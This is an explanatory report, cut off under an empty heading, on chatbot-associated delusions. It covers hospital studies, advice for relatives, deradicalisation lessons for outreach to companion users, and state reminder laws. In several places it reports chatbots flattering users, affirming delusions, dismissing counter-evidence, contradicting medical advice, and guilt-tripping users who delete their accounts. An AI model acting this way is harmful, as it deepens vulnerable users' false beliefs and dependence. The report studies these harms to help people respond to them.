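The psychiatrist Ragy Girgis, interviewed for the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, places unusual ideas and delusions on a single scale of conviction. Anything from 1% to 99% is an unusual idea or a weakened form of delusion, and only 100% is a delusion. He thinks most people hold a few unusual ideas. Because the difference lies in conviction, a relative would do well to ask "How sure are you?" and remember the answer in case it changes.

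Certainty alone doesn't prove that someone is ill, since many healthy people are certain about their religion. Briefly's *How Can You Help a Loved One Suffering From Delusions?* adds that delusions are typically about the believer, based on inner experience and held by that person alone, while conspiracy theories tend to be shared. A chatbot makes it harder to tell whether a belief is shared, because it can seem to hold the belief too. Relatives don't have to make the diagnosis, and Girgis says psychiatrists take years to learn how.

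"AI psychosis" is a press term that some clinicians have adopted, but no diagnostic manual lists it. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, said in *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis* (Hart, 2025) that "psychosis" may be the wrong word. The reported cases mostly involve delusions, without the hallucinations and disordered thinking that usually go with psychosis.

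Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident quoted in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, prefers "AI-associated psychosis" to "AI psychosis" because the shorter term makes AI sound like the cause. For one of his patients, taking a lot of showers is an early sign of mania, and heavy chatbot use could also be an early sign rather than a cause. A relative should probably avoid both terms, along with "addicted".

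### What the chatbot contributes

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), the largest hospital study so far, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. It found 28 people (0.013%) whose chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms. In 18 cases, the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified symptoms that were already there or just emerging. In six, the chatbot had become the subject of the delusion. In only three cases, it seemed to have set off symptoms in someone who had been healthy.

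The true number is probably higher, because the search could only find patients whose clinicians had written about their chatbot use, and few clinicians ask about it. Of the 28 patients, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, but 25 had taken psychiatric medication before, so many of those new to psychosis already had a history of mental illness.

Individual cases show that a false belief can have several causes. *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot encouraged her, according to Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, but she was also short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man whose chatbot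 supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They consider the chatbot a contributing factor but not the main cause, since drugs had induced his mania.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots encouraged users' sense of grandeur and spoke to them affectionately, and that the conversations were full of misconceptions about AI sentience. Conversations about the user's relationship with the chatbot tended to run extremely long, so someone who loves a chatbot may give it more time to encourage a false belief.

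Newer chatbots still have this problem. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on 677 conversations built from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and the chatbots behaved in ways typical of those spirals. Restricting chatbots to true statements might not be enough either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated a perfectly rational user talking to a flattering chatbot. The restriction made the user less likely to become certain of something false but did not eliminate the risk, presumably because the chatbot could still select which true statements to present.

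A chatbot can probably strengthen a delusion, but it is much less clear whether it can cause one in somebody who would otherwise have stayed well. A relative can act without knowing the answer, because the person needs sleep, company and an assessment either way.

### What clinicians advise

The first step is to ask about the belief and listen to the whole answer. People close to the user may know less than they think. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man whose friends knew he was excited about an AI project but didn't know how deeply involved he had become. Useful questions include "When did you first notice this?" and "What do you think you have to do because of it?" The second matters more, because it can uncover a dangerous plan.

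Clinicians advise against arguing. The therapist Emily Hemendinger says in *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (Hastings, 2025) that telling people to snap out of it only pushes them further away. Runkle (2019), a college teacher who became psychotic in midlife, describes how arguing failed with her. She told her brother that the helicopters over her house were spying on her for the college. He asked why the military would spend so much on one part-time instructor. She saw his point and concluded that she must be central to an anti-terrorism investigation.

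Agreeing with Runkle did harm too. When another relative advised her not to reveal all her "evidence" at once, she was relieved that somebody else finally saw cause for suspicion.

Runkle's sister responded better. When Runkle said the neighbours had closed their blinds as part of the investigation, her sister said she saw it "a little differently" and suggested that they were keeping out the sun. She stayed calm and didn't insist that her explanation was more rational. Runkle says this let her question her own theory without feeling dismissed.

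The sister could do the same. If her brother says that Max is suffering, she could answer, "That must be horrible to think about. I see it differently. I think the program writes what a suffering person would write." Reflective listening needs more care here than in an ordinary conversation. If she repeats his belief back to him as "Max is trapped and only you can help", she could sound as if she agrees, so she should begin with "You feel" or "You believe".

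Staying in contact with the person matters more than winning any one argument. Harrison Dupré, in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, describes a woman whose son was in crisis after using methamphetamine and talking constantly to ChatGPT. On some nights he didn't want her near him but wanted to know she was in the house, so she sat at the top of the stairs and talked to him from there. A member of a support group for such families texted her as she did.

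Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend restoring sleep, limiting chatbot use, cutting down on drugs and strengthening human support. Girgis's first priority is for the person to use the chatbot less or stop altogether. That makes sense if the chatbot confirms the belief every day, but he talks about *asking* the person to do this. If a relative seizes the phone, the person may come to believe that the relative is plotting against them. Asking the person not to use the chatbot overnight is a reasonable start because it also protects their sleep.

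It is worth continuing to encourage an early assessment even if the person resists at first. Psychiatrist Stephan Taylor told Gavin, in *AI and psychosis*, that people who get specialised care sooner are more likely to respond to treatment. Someone who denies having delusions may still agree to see a doctor about exhaustion. Michelle West, a psychologist interviewed by Hastings, suggests making help sound normal, for instance by mentioning one's own therapy and saying that the person deserves support. The relative should tell the doctor about the chatbot, since the doctor may not ask. If the person refuses to go, the relative can usually still call an early psychosis clinic for advice.

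Nearly all of this is expert opinion based on other kinds of psychosis. Taylor had not yet treated a patient with psychosis triggered by a chatbot. Runkle's account covers one person's experience, which did not involve chatbots, and she warns that her sister's method may fail when symptoms are severe. No trial appears to have compared ways of responding to a delusion that a chatbot has encouraged.

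### Criticism at home and relapse

The best research behind the advice comes from studies of families living with schizophrenia. Researchers interview a relative about the patient and rate how much criticism, hostility and emotional over-involvement the relative shows, which together are called expressed emotion. *Caregiving processes and expressed emotion in psychosis, a cross-cultural, meta-analytic review* (O'Driscoll, Sener and colleagues, 2019) pooled 34 studies of 1,982 patients. Patients whose relatives showed high expressed emotion were 95% more likely to relapse.

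Criticism may not cause all of those relapses, because sicker patients may provoke more of it. Trials of family programmes are better evidence, since the programmes change what relatives do. They teach relatives about the illness and help them solve problems and handle crises.

| Review | Comparison | Effect on relapse |
|---|---|---|
| *Family therapy for persons with schizophrenia* | Family programmes against standard care | Effect size 0.55 after treatment, 0.62 a year later |
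| *A systematic review of the international published literature* | Family programmes against usual care, 3,838 people | Effect size 0.42 (plausible range 0.35 to 0.49) |
| *The Effect of Family Interventions on Relapse and Rehospitalization in Schizophrenia* | Treatment with and without relatives, 25 studies | Relapse rate 20% lower |

The three reviews agree that family programmes help by a small to moderate amount, but they overlap, so their findings aren't independent. Some of the benefit may come from medication, which patients took more reliably when their families had taken part. Relatives may not need anything elaborate. According to *Evidence-based psychosocial interventions in schizophrenia*, a recent comparison found that teaching families about the illness prevented relapse better than more complex programmes did.

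These findings support staying calm and learning about psychosis, but they don't show what exactly to say, and they concern people who already had a diagnosis. Results have been less consistent for people in the early stages of psychosis (Claxton, Onwumere and Fornells-Ambrojo, 2017, *Do Family Interventions Improve Outcomes in Early Psychosis?*). This is a serious gap because many of Bergson and colleagues' patients were in their first episode.

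Many families learn a method called LEAP, which stands for listen, empathise, agree and partner. "Agree" means finding something both people accept, such as the person's exhaustion, and "partner" means working on it together. LEAP resembles what Runkle's sister did, but there is little evidence for it. *Family psychoeducation to support patients with psychotic illness* describes a pilot that taught LEAP to 14 carers as part of a nine-week course. The pilot had no comparison group, so any improvement could have come from the rest of the course or from the passage of time. LEAP is a sensible way to remember the advice, and a relative who finds it awkward can do without it.

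### When facts can help

The advice not to argue seems to conflict with a well-known experiment. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with the language model GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers instructed the model to argue against the theory with a randomly chosen 60% of participants, using facts that answered each person's evidence. The others discussed a neutral topic with it.

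Belief fell by 21% among people who got the counter-arguments and by 1% among the rest, a difference of 16.8 points on the belief scale. It had not risen again two months later. The same researchers reported two replications in the same paper, finding a difference of 12.3 points in a second sample and 11.0 in a third, less attentive one.

Tailoring may explain why this worked so much better than the recorded argument and the ridicule in the Hungarian experiment. Believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them, and a general rebuttal doesn't address the evidence that convinced them. Still, nearly three quarters of the people who got the counter-arguments in the first study continued to think their theory more likely true than false. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among those who considered the theory most important to their view of the world.

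The participants were online survey-takers, and their theories were mostly about public events, such as the 2020 US election and the COVID-19 pandemic. None of them had to give up a special mission or a partner, so the results provide little evidence about delusions. But they do show that evidence can change some strange beliefs, so a relative should not assume that it never will.

The experiment's results also show that a chatbot can weaken false beliefs as well as strengthen them. The model in the experiment had instructions to change people's minds, while a companion chatbot tends to go along with its user. Asking a different chatbot for criticism might help someone who wants it, though nobody has shown that this is safe for a person who may be psychotic.

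Facts are most likely to help when the person admits some doubt, asks for evidence and believes something that can be checked. Harrison Dupré reports a similar view from the moderators of the Spiral Support Group, the peer group that supported the woman on the stairs. They say they have had most success with people who had already begun to doubt, and that spiritual delusions are much harder to challenge than scientific ones, which can sometimes be proved wrong.

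Facts probably won't change the person's mind if they are certain of the belief, see hidden messages to themselves in ordinary events, or have barely slept. Another warning sign is that they expand the belief to explain away each objection, as Runkle did. After that happens once or twice, the relative should stop offering evidence and go back to asking how the person is.

### A friend who has overturned physics

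404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* begins with a real case. Michael asked online for help with a programming project, and his friend David offered to look at it. The code made no sense and mostly didn't run. Michael then sent thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations and said he had found a critical flaw in humanity's understanding of physics. The three replies below are invented.

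If David told Michael, "This is gibberish. ChatGPT is telling you what you want to hear," he would probably be right, and a mildly overexcited friend might laugh and agree. But Michael spoke as if his discovery were obvious. He could paste the remark into ChatGPT, and chatbots in such conversations often dismiss counter-evidence, according to Stanford HAI. Michael would then have a rebuttal, and he would no longer have David to talk to.

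Telling Michael "That's incredible. You should send it to a university" avoids an argument for an evening. But it also gives him his first endorsement from a human, and he might quote it to his family or quit his job because of it.

"You've put a huge amount into this, and I can see how exciting it is. I see it differently, because the code didn't run when I tried it. What result would convince you that it's wrong?" This is the best of the three. David acknowledges the excitement without sharing the belief, and he bases his disagreement on something he saw himself. His question also tests how certain Michael is.

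If Michael names a result that would prove him wrong, he and David can write down what would count as failure and then check it together. A physicist they both trust could help choose the test. If Michael says that nothing could prove him wrong, or that the code fails because someone is sabotaging it, David should stop discussing the physics. He could ask, "When did you last get a proper night's sleep?" and then find out who else has noticed a change.

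David could also tell Michael another person's story. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, thought he and ChatGPT were teaching language models to feel empathy. He began to recover after seeing a television report about Allan Brooks, a man from Toronto. ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough, and it had told both men very similar things. A story like this lets the listener draw the conclusion himself, but it doesn't always work. Brooks told Harrison Dupré that he gets just as many emails from people who insist that their own discoveries are real.

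If Michael starts to doubt the belief, he may feel humiliated and lose a project that gave his life purpose. If Michael seems hopeless, David should ask him about suicide.

### When to get urgent help

A strange belief is a reason to arrange an assessment soon, but it is not an emergency in itself if the person is eating, sleeping and going to work. The signs below require action the same day.

| Sign | What to do |
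|---|---|
| Talk of suicide, or of joining the chatbot by dying | Ask whether they have a plan, stay with them, move medicines and weapons out of reach if that is safe, and call a crisis line or emergency services |
| Threats, or certainty that a particular person is an enemy | Get yourself and others away, call emergency services, and make sure the person at risk knows |
| Voices or a chatbot giving orders to do something dangerous | Ask what the orders are, don't leave the person alone unless you are in danger, and call emergency services |
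| Several days with almost no sleep, food or water | Get a medical assessment that day, even if they seem full of energy |
| Sudden confusion, or abruptly stopping essential medication | Call a doctor or go to an emergency department, and take the medicine packets |
| A plan to act on the belief at once, such as giving away savings or disappearing with a child | Try to delay it, and call a crisis team; call the police if a child is at risk |

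A person's certainty that they have an enemy belongs on this list even if they have made no threats. The Connecticut man who killed his mother had come to believe she was a danger to him.

In the United States, anyone can call or text 988, the suicide and crisis line, including people worried about someone else. In other countries, the local emergency number is the safest choice if a relative doesn't know the crisis line. The caller should say that this is a mental health emergency, describe what the person has said and done, and mention any weapons or drugs. They can also ask whether a mental health crisis team is available.

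While waiting for help, the relative should speak quietly, keep the room calm and avoid discussing the belief. "I'm worried about you, and I've asked someone to come and help" is honest and gives the person little to argue with. If the person becomes violent, the relative should leave and wait somewhere safe. The chats can help the clinicians, but nobody should struggle over a phone to get them.

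## Reaching people who have not asked for help: lessons from deradicalisation

Some people whose chatbot use is harming them have nobody close enough to notice signs such as missed work. They may live alone, or have stopped answering their relatives' calls. Anyone who wants to reach them, such as a charity, a campaigner or a former user, starts as a stranger. Deradicalisation workers, who try to draw people away from violent movements, have long experience of this problem but much less evidence that their methods work.

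Companion users are not extremists, and most harm no one. A campaign that treated them as a threat would add to public stigma and give them good reason to distrust the next person who wrote to them. Companions can also help their users in ways that extremist movements do not, such as by reminding a depressed woman to take her medication.

Outreach to chatbot users shares one problem with deradicalisation, which is that the person being approached gets a sense of belonging from the bond and expects hostility from outsiders. An extremist group can give a lonely member friends and a purpose, and it warns them that outsiders will be against them. A chatbot companion and a forum of fellow users can also give someone a sense of belonging, and many users have already met with contempt. A stranger who writes to either of them can't replace what they have and will probably arouse suspicion.

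### Counter-narratives and the people they are meant for

A counter-narrative is a message meant to weaken the appeal of an extremist story. In a typical one, a former Islamic State (ISIS) fighter describes what he saw in the group. The equivalent for chatbots might be a video in which a woman explains how she came to spend her evenings talking to her chatbot companion.

In *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 886 American Muslims to read one of nine short counter-narratives or a neutral passage about political systems. The counter-narratives came from the US government, an imam or an ISIS defector. Some described the suffering ISIS had caused, some accused Islamist groups of exploiting people for power and money, and some quoted the Quran against killing. Participants then rated their support for ISIS on a seven-point scale.

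On average, the messages reduced support slightly, but only two of the nine clearly did so individually. The defector's accusation of exploitation lowered support by about 0.8 points, and the imam's description of suffering lowered it by about 0.5.

But people with a high need for closure, a preference for firm answers over ambiguity, responded worse to five of the nine messages than people with a low need. Participants had answered two questions about this trait before reading the messages, and earlier research had linked it to extremist views. Bélanger and colleagues attribute the difference to reactance and conclude that the messages backfired among the people most at risk.

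There are two reasons to doubt the backfire. First, the questions used to measure need for closure asked whether people enjoy a structured life and dislike unpredictable situations, which is true of many people who will never join an extremist group. Second, the follow-up tests show that support for ISIS rose with need for closure among people who read certain messages. They don't show that, among people with a high need for closure, those who read a message supported ISIS more than those who read the neutral passage.

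All nine comparisons also relied on the same control group of about 90 people. In that group, people with a higher need for closure tended to support ISIS slightly less. This may have been chance, and if so, it would have made every message look worse. Nearly half the sample had completed a postgraduate degree, yet average support for ISIS was 3 out of 7, which is high enough to raise doubts about how carefully participants read the questions.

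A campaigner should therefore treat backfire as a real possibility, though nobody has firmly established it. A video about AI companions could put off people who have never tried one while hardening those who love theirs, and an average across all viewers would hide this. The accusation of exploitation was the only theme that showed no clear sign of backfiring. It mentioned groups that prey on loneliness, so it was closer to criticism of a company than of its users. But each message had about 90 readers, so a moderate backfire could have gone undetected.

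Other research gives little reason to expect large benefits. *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies, mostly of university and high-school students. Counter-narratives had a small overall effect on risk factors such as hostility towards another group. Stories about people who defied a stereotype helped, while straightforward persuasion had no significant effect. Few studies measured whether people intended to act violently, and those that did gave discouraging results. The equivalent for chatbots would be a campaign that changes what people say about AI companions but not how they use them.

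Those were mostly experiments. Treacy, Reed and Glazzard (2024), in *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns targeting terrorism*, looked at real campaigns. They found 30 evaluations of 25 campaigns and rated 21 of the evaluations as low quality and only one as high. Many evaluators relied on counts of views, likes and comments. Only three evaluations directly measured attitudes to extremism. Two found no significant change, and the third found that some attitudes improved and others got worse.

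Many of the campaigns also seem to have reached people who already opposed extremist violence. In one evaluation that Treacy and colleagues describe, YouTube's recommendations could take a viewer from a counter-narrative to an extremist video within two clicks. A warning about companion apps could likewise lead someone to download one, much as a funny TikTok video introduced one of Chen and Hiniker's participants to Character.AI.

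### Private messages from strangers

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank in London, tried a more personal approach, copying extremist recruiters, who often write privately to people who seem interested. *One to One Online Interventions* (Frenett and Dow) describes a 2015 pilot in which ISD recruited ten former extremists to write to Facebook users who seemed drawn to violent groups. *Counter Conversations* (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, 2018) reports on a larger programme, funded by Facebook, that added professional counsellors and survivors of extremist violence.

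| | Pilot | Larger programme |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 76 messages sent | 569 people |
| Replied | 59% of those who saw the message replied or reacted in another way, such as blocking the sender | 112 people (20% of everyone contacted) |
| Exchanged five or more messages | Most of those who replied | 76 people |
| Showed a possible sign of benefit | Not counted | 8 people |

The reply rates are closer than they look. The pilot's figure leaves out the roughly four in ten people who never saw the message, and it counts blocking the sender as a reaction. ISD also paid Facebook to deliver the pilot's messages to people's main inboxes. Messages in the larger programme went to a second inbox that many users may not have known about.

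Eight people, 1.4% of those contacted, showed signs of benefit, such as saying the conversation had changed their mind or asking to continue it by phone or in person. Of those who said they had changed their mind, two in five stopped posting extremist material on their Facebook pages, though they could have kept reading it in private.

Neither programme compared its results with similar people who received no message, so even these few changes may have had other causes. Harm is just as hard to measure. Some people blocked the messenger or became aggressive, and Davey and colleagues accept that the contact may have hardened some of them.

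The tone of the first message seemed to matter. In the pilot, casual and sympathetic messages got replies more than 80% of the time, and some other tones got none. The most successful messengers told their own story and offered help without judging. Messages of about a paragraph did better than one-liners or long letters. In the larger programme, a casual tone also worked fairly well, but an argumentative one drew more replies from the far right, though some of those people may only have been arguing back.

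The messengers chose their own tones, so a tone that seemed to work may just be one that skilled messengers prefer. In the pilot, one messenger got replies to over 90% of their messages and two got none. Far-right contacts were more likely than Islamist ones to respond in the pilot, but less likely in the larger programme. Differences between groups this small are weak evidence.

The messenger who had the longest and most promising conversations in the larger programme began by asking people to say more about what they were posting, then disagreed gently. Vague friendliness, such as a remark about someone's love of Jane Austen, did not work. Replying quickly also helped. The messenger who answered fastest kept more than 80% of conversations going, including one that lasted over 500 exchanges. Anyone trying to draw a lonely person away from a chatbot is competing with something that replies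 in seconds.

Former extremists were the most likely to get a first reply, but they had the fewest conversations because they were busy with other work. Counsellors had the most conversations, and survivors had the longest. A charity that wants to talk to companion users might therefore do well to have a former user write the first message and a counsellor available for whoever replies.

### How exit programmes work

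Exit programmes work with people for months or years. Norway set up an early one in the 1990s for young neo-Nazis, and other European countries followed. Each participant usually has a mentor, who may be a social worker or a former extremist. Davey and colleagues explain that the mentor needs time to build trust before discussing the ideology or whatever drew the participant to it.

Mentors often address practical problems first. Someone leaving a violent group may need a safe place to live, a job, or help with debts. They may also lose all their friends at once, so mentors help them mend old relationships or find somewhere new to spend their evenings. Beliefs tend to change late, if at all. Practitioners distinguish disengagement (leaving the group and its violence) from deradicalisation (giving up its ideas), and some clients manage only disengagement.

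Nobody knows how well these programmes work. A programme may report that few of its clients return to extremism, but many volunteered and might have left anyway. Hardly any evaluations compare clients with similar people who got no help. Davey and colleagues admit that staff often can't be sure whether someone has really changed their mind, and Frenett and Dow say that practitioners disagree about whether to discuss ideology at all.

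Still, the order is sensible for someone who is dependent on a chatbot. A volunteer can help them see a doctor about their sleep, or go with them to the first evening of a chess club, without settling whether the companion loves them, and they may go on believing that it does. But someone planning to act on a dangerous belief needs a clinician quickly.

Companion users also have an advantage over people leaving an extremist group, because they can build a new life without first giving up the companion. They can join a chess club, for example, and still tell the companion about it.

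### Former users as messengers

In theory, a former user makes a good messenger because they know what the bond feels like and can't easily be accused of sneering. Research on extremism gives this some support. In Bélanger and colleagues' experiment, a defector lowered support for ISIS only slightly more than an imam or the government did. Treacy and colleagues found that viewers mostly accepted former extremists as authentic, but a few thought them stupid or weak, or doubted their remorse.

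For chatbots, the only evidence is individual stories. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes James, who spent $900 on computer equipment to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. He was still trying when he came across a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, a Toronto man who believed he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Within a few paragraphs, James realised that the same thing had happened to him.

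Journalists heard about James because he joined Brooks's support group after reading the article. They are less likely to hear from people who read it and felt nothing. No trial appears to have tested whether former users are more persuasive than other people.

The story probably has to match the listener. Brooks's experience closely resembled James's, but a woman who loves her companion and knows it is software would see little of herself in Brooks's story and might even take the comparison as an insult. She has more in common with the participant in Chen and Hiniker's study who turned to a chatbot after a breakup and deleted the app once she was seeing friends again. That story would make a less gripping video, so campaigners might be tempted to use Brooks's instead.

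A former user should also be free to mention what they miss. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes a man who was in hospital after a delusional relationship with a chatbot companion. He is recovering and accepts that she wasn't sentient, but his nephew says he still craves her somewhat or wishes she had been real. A listener who has found comfort in a chatbot is more likely to trust a former user who admits to such feelings than one who describes only the harm.

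The same longing is a reason not to rush former users into this work. Hearing strangers talk about their companions every evening could draw them back. ISD required messengers in its larger programme to attend regular supervision sessions, where they could talk about the strain. In the pilot, it had to replace four messengers who couldn't find the time. A charity that relies on former users should pay them, give them someone to talk to, and make it easy for them to stop.

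Former users can also pass on practical knowledge, such as what to expect when deleting an account. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a message that Character.AI showed people who were deleting their accounts, warning that they would lose "the love that we shared".

But what worked for one person may not suit another. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about compulsive chatbot use and found three patterns. Some people were absorbed in role-play, some were attached to a companion, and some couldn't stop asking questions. Finding a substitute activity seemed to help role-players most. A former role-player who took up writing stories might therefore give poor advice to someone grieving for a companion.

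### Recovery and support groups

The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, runs the best-known group for people harmed by chatbots, the one whose moderator texted the woman on the stairs. Etienne Brisson, the nephew of the man who loved AlisS, founded the project in 2025 after finding almost no help for families. He searched Reddit for similar stories and wrote to about 25 strangers in the first week. Around ten replied, and six of them described a death or a hospital stay.

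That is twice the reply rate of ISD's larger programme, though 25 people is a tiny number. Brisson also had an easier task, because the people he wrote to had already posted about a bad experience, and he was inviting them to share it rather than asking them to change.

The group meets by video and talks on Discord, a chat platform. Moderators interview applicants by video before letting them in. According to Harrison Dupré, they became stricter after people in crisis joined and posted long messages, often written by AI, defending their beliefs. New members write an introduction, and many are struck by how similar the others are to their own. They can attend a meeting with the camera and microphone off.

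The Discord is open day and night because chatbots are too. When someone goes back to their chatbot, the moderators write to tell them they can return to the group, and Brooks says people often do within a week or so. This is sensible, since shame might otherwise keep them away. James values the group because its members disagree with him and take time to answer, which ChatGPT never did.

Relatives have a separate channel because a person who has only just begun to doubt may still talk about the chatbot with reverence, which is painful for someone whose marriage has ended over one. A woman whose mother is close to a chatbot told Michigan Public that the group spares her from wondering whether her husband and friends are tired of hearing about it. Relatives and former users can also join a weekly call, where former users explain how important and understood the chatbot made them feel, and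 hear from relatives what such an absence did to a family.

The group has clear limits. It formed around delusions, so someone who is happily in love with a companion, or who merely stays up too late, may feel out of place. Its moderators stress that it isn't therapy. The Hustle reports that it has about 400 members, that about 20 people attend meetings each week, and that Brisson can afford to run it for another year and a half. The project also works with lawyers who are suing AI companies, and Brooks, its first employee, is one of the plaintiffs. The lawsuits may be worthwhile, but people in distress should be able to get support without feeling obliged to share their story with anyone.

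Someone who is dependent but not delusional could try Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous (ITAA), a twelve-step fellowship modelled on the groups that help drinkers. ITAA's *Recovering from AI Addiction* invites people to free daily meetings, however small they think their problem is. The word "addicts" will put some people off, so a relative who suggests a meeting can let the person decide whether the word fits.

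No evaluation of any of these groups seems to exist. Even for alcohol and drugs, researchers don't yet know whether online recovery forums increase support or reduce use, according to the Recovery Research Institute's *Links to recovery*. Praise from current members is weak evidence, because people who got nothing from a group have probably left it.

A group with more applicants than places could find out without spending much. It could randomly assign people to join now or in two months, then compare how well the two sets of people sleep, how long they spend with the chatbot and how often they see friends. Anyone in danger should get help at once and not be randomly assigned.

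### When a stranger may make contact

ISD could justify writing to strangers because they had publicly supported violence. A woman who posts a photo of the ring her chatbot chose has given strangers no comparable reason to contact her. If she seems content, a stranger who is worried about AI companions should leave her alone.

Many people do ask for help, though. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) reports that teenagers asked how to quit in 11% of their posts about Character.AI. In other posts, they described deleting the app and reinstalling it days or weeks later. Former users who want to help could start by answering such posts, since replying to them is not an intrusion.

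Suppose someone writes on a public forum that they have deleted their companion four times this month and keep going back. A former user could reply, "It took me six tries. Eleven at night was the worst, so I started ringing my cousin then. If you want to compare notes, you're welcome to message me. If not, good luck tonight." Like the messages that worked in ISD's pilot, this reply is short and casual and tells a personal story. It also leaves the next step to the other person.

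Private messages need more care. The sender should give their name, any organisation they work for and their reason for writing, and make clear that the person needn't answer. ISD's messengers in the larger programme stopped after two attempts, and one attempt is enough for somebody who is no danger to others. Adults shouldn't write privately to teenagers they don't know, but they can reply in public or alert the forum's moderators. If a post suggests suicide, anyone who sees it should reply with a crisis line and report it to the platform straight away.

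Campaigners who hide their purpose may lose the people who ask about it. In ISD's larger programme, messengers had to reveal that they were part of a counter-extremism project only if someone asked. Seven people did. Two blocked the messenger immediately, one replied angrily and then blocked them, three stopped answering, and one continued the conversation aggressively.

These seven people found out about the project partway through a conversation with someone who had seemed merely curious. They may have been angry about the concealment as much as the project, so their reaction doesn't show that honesty fails. In the pilot, the messages that worked best openly described the sender's past and offered help. Pseudonyms slightly increased first replies but seemed to make longer conversations harder. One man told an anonymous messenger that he couldn't trust anything from somebody hiding behind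 a name. Treacy and colleagues found that viewers distrusted campaigns with hidden sponsors. Deception would be wrong even if it worked, because people can't consent to a conversation whose purpose they don't know.

Privacy is a separate problem. ISD's staff compiled a risk profile of each person from public posts, and in the pilot they referred some people in Britain to police contacts because those people seemed about to travel to Syria. Frenett and Dow acknowledge that these users may have thought their opinions were private. Attachment to a chatbot can't justify that kind of intrusion the way an imminent threat to life can, so nobody should compile lists of companion users, copy their posts elsewhere or tell their families.

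Using software to search for people in trouble would make this worse, because it would often be wrong. In ISD's larger programme, software flagged about 7,000 people as using violent or extremist language. When staff checked a sample of 1,600, they selected only about half for contact. Software looking for delusions on a companion forum would probably flag the woman who bought baby clothes with her chatbot, although she knew she was role-playing.

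Campaigners also shouldn't join a companion forum by pretending to have an AI partner. Members confide there because they believe everyone else is in the same position. Some have already moved to invite-only groups for fear of harassment, and one exposed impostor could drive more of them out of reach. An outsider with something useful to offer, such as a list of therapists who won't ridicule members, can ask the moderators to post it, and should accept a refusal.

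Accepting a refusal can also be good tactics. In ISD's pilot, one man turned down a former extremist's offer of help with "I don't need no help I like me for me." The former extremist didn't press him, and a week later the man wrote back and asked for help.

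## Writing and testing public messages and in-app warnings

A headline or in-app notice reaches everyone in the same words, whether they have never tried an AI companion or are in love with one. Its author sees few of the reactions and, unlike someone writing to one person, can't stop when a reader says no, so most of the care has to come before release.

Lawmakers have relied mostly on the non-human reminder, a notice in a chatbot product that tells users they are talking to software. New York and California both require companies to show this reminder to at least some users.

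### What New York and California require

The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires companies to tell AI companion users of every age that they are not communicating with a human. California's first law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), mostly protects minors. Both states passed stricter rules for under-18s in autumn 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text of California's, and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* describes New York's.

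| Law | Users | Main requirement | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Everyone | A "not human" notice at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues | Now |
| California, 2025 | Everyone | A "not human" notice, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled | Now |
| California, 2025 | Known minors | A reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Now, but the 2026 law deletes it |
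| California, 2026 | Under-18s | Periodic AI notices in language suited to a child; by default, one hour per session and two hours a day | July 2027 |
| New York, 2026 | Under-18s | A ban on 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature, including pretending to be human | January 2027 |

A Californian adult who uses a clearly labelled companion app may therefore never see a reminder. Californian teenagers may also go without one for six months, because new state laws usually take effect on 1 January, which would end the three-hour reminder before its replacement starts. The legislature could still close that gap.

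The three-hour interval is too long for many people who need help. The brother who comes home at midnight and talks to Max until three would see one notice when he started and another as he put down the phone.

The wording matters too. In *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, says that New York also requires companies to tell users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". The section in force doesn't include that phrase. It only requires companies to say that the user is not talking to a human, which nearly every companion user already accepts. The claim about emotion would be more contentious. In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, points out that people can know something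 isn't human and still feel that it is a bit sentient.

For children, both states now go beyond reminders and restrict what the chatbot may write. California's new law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, New York's covers flattery and outputs that are deceptive about the companion's lack of sentience. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by LaCasse, thinks it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

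### Whether reminders work

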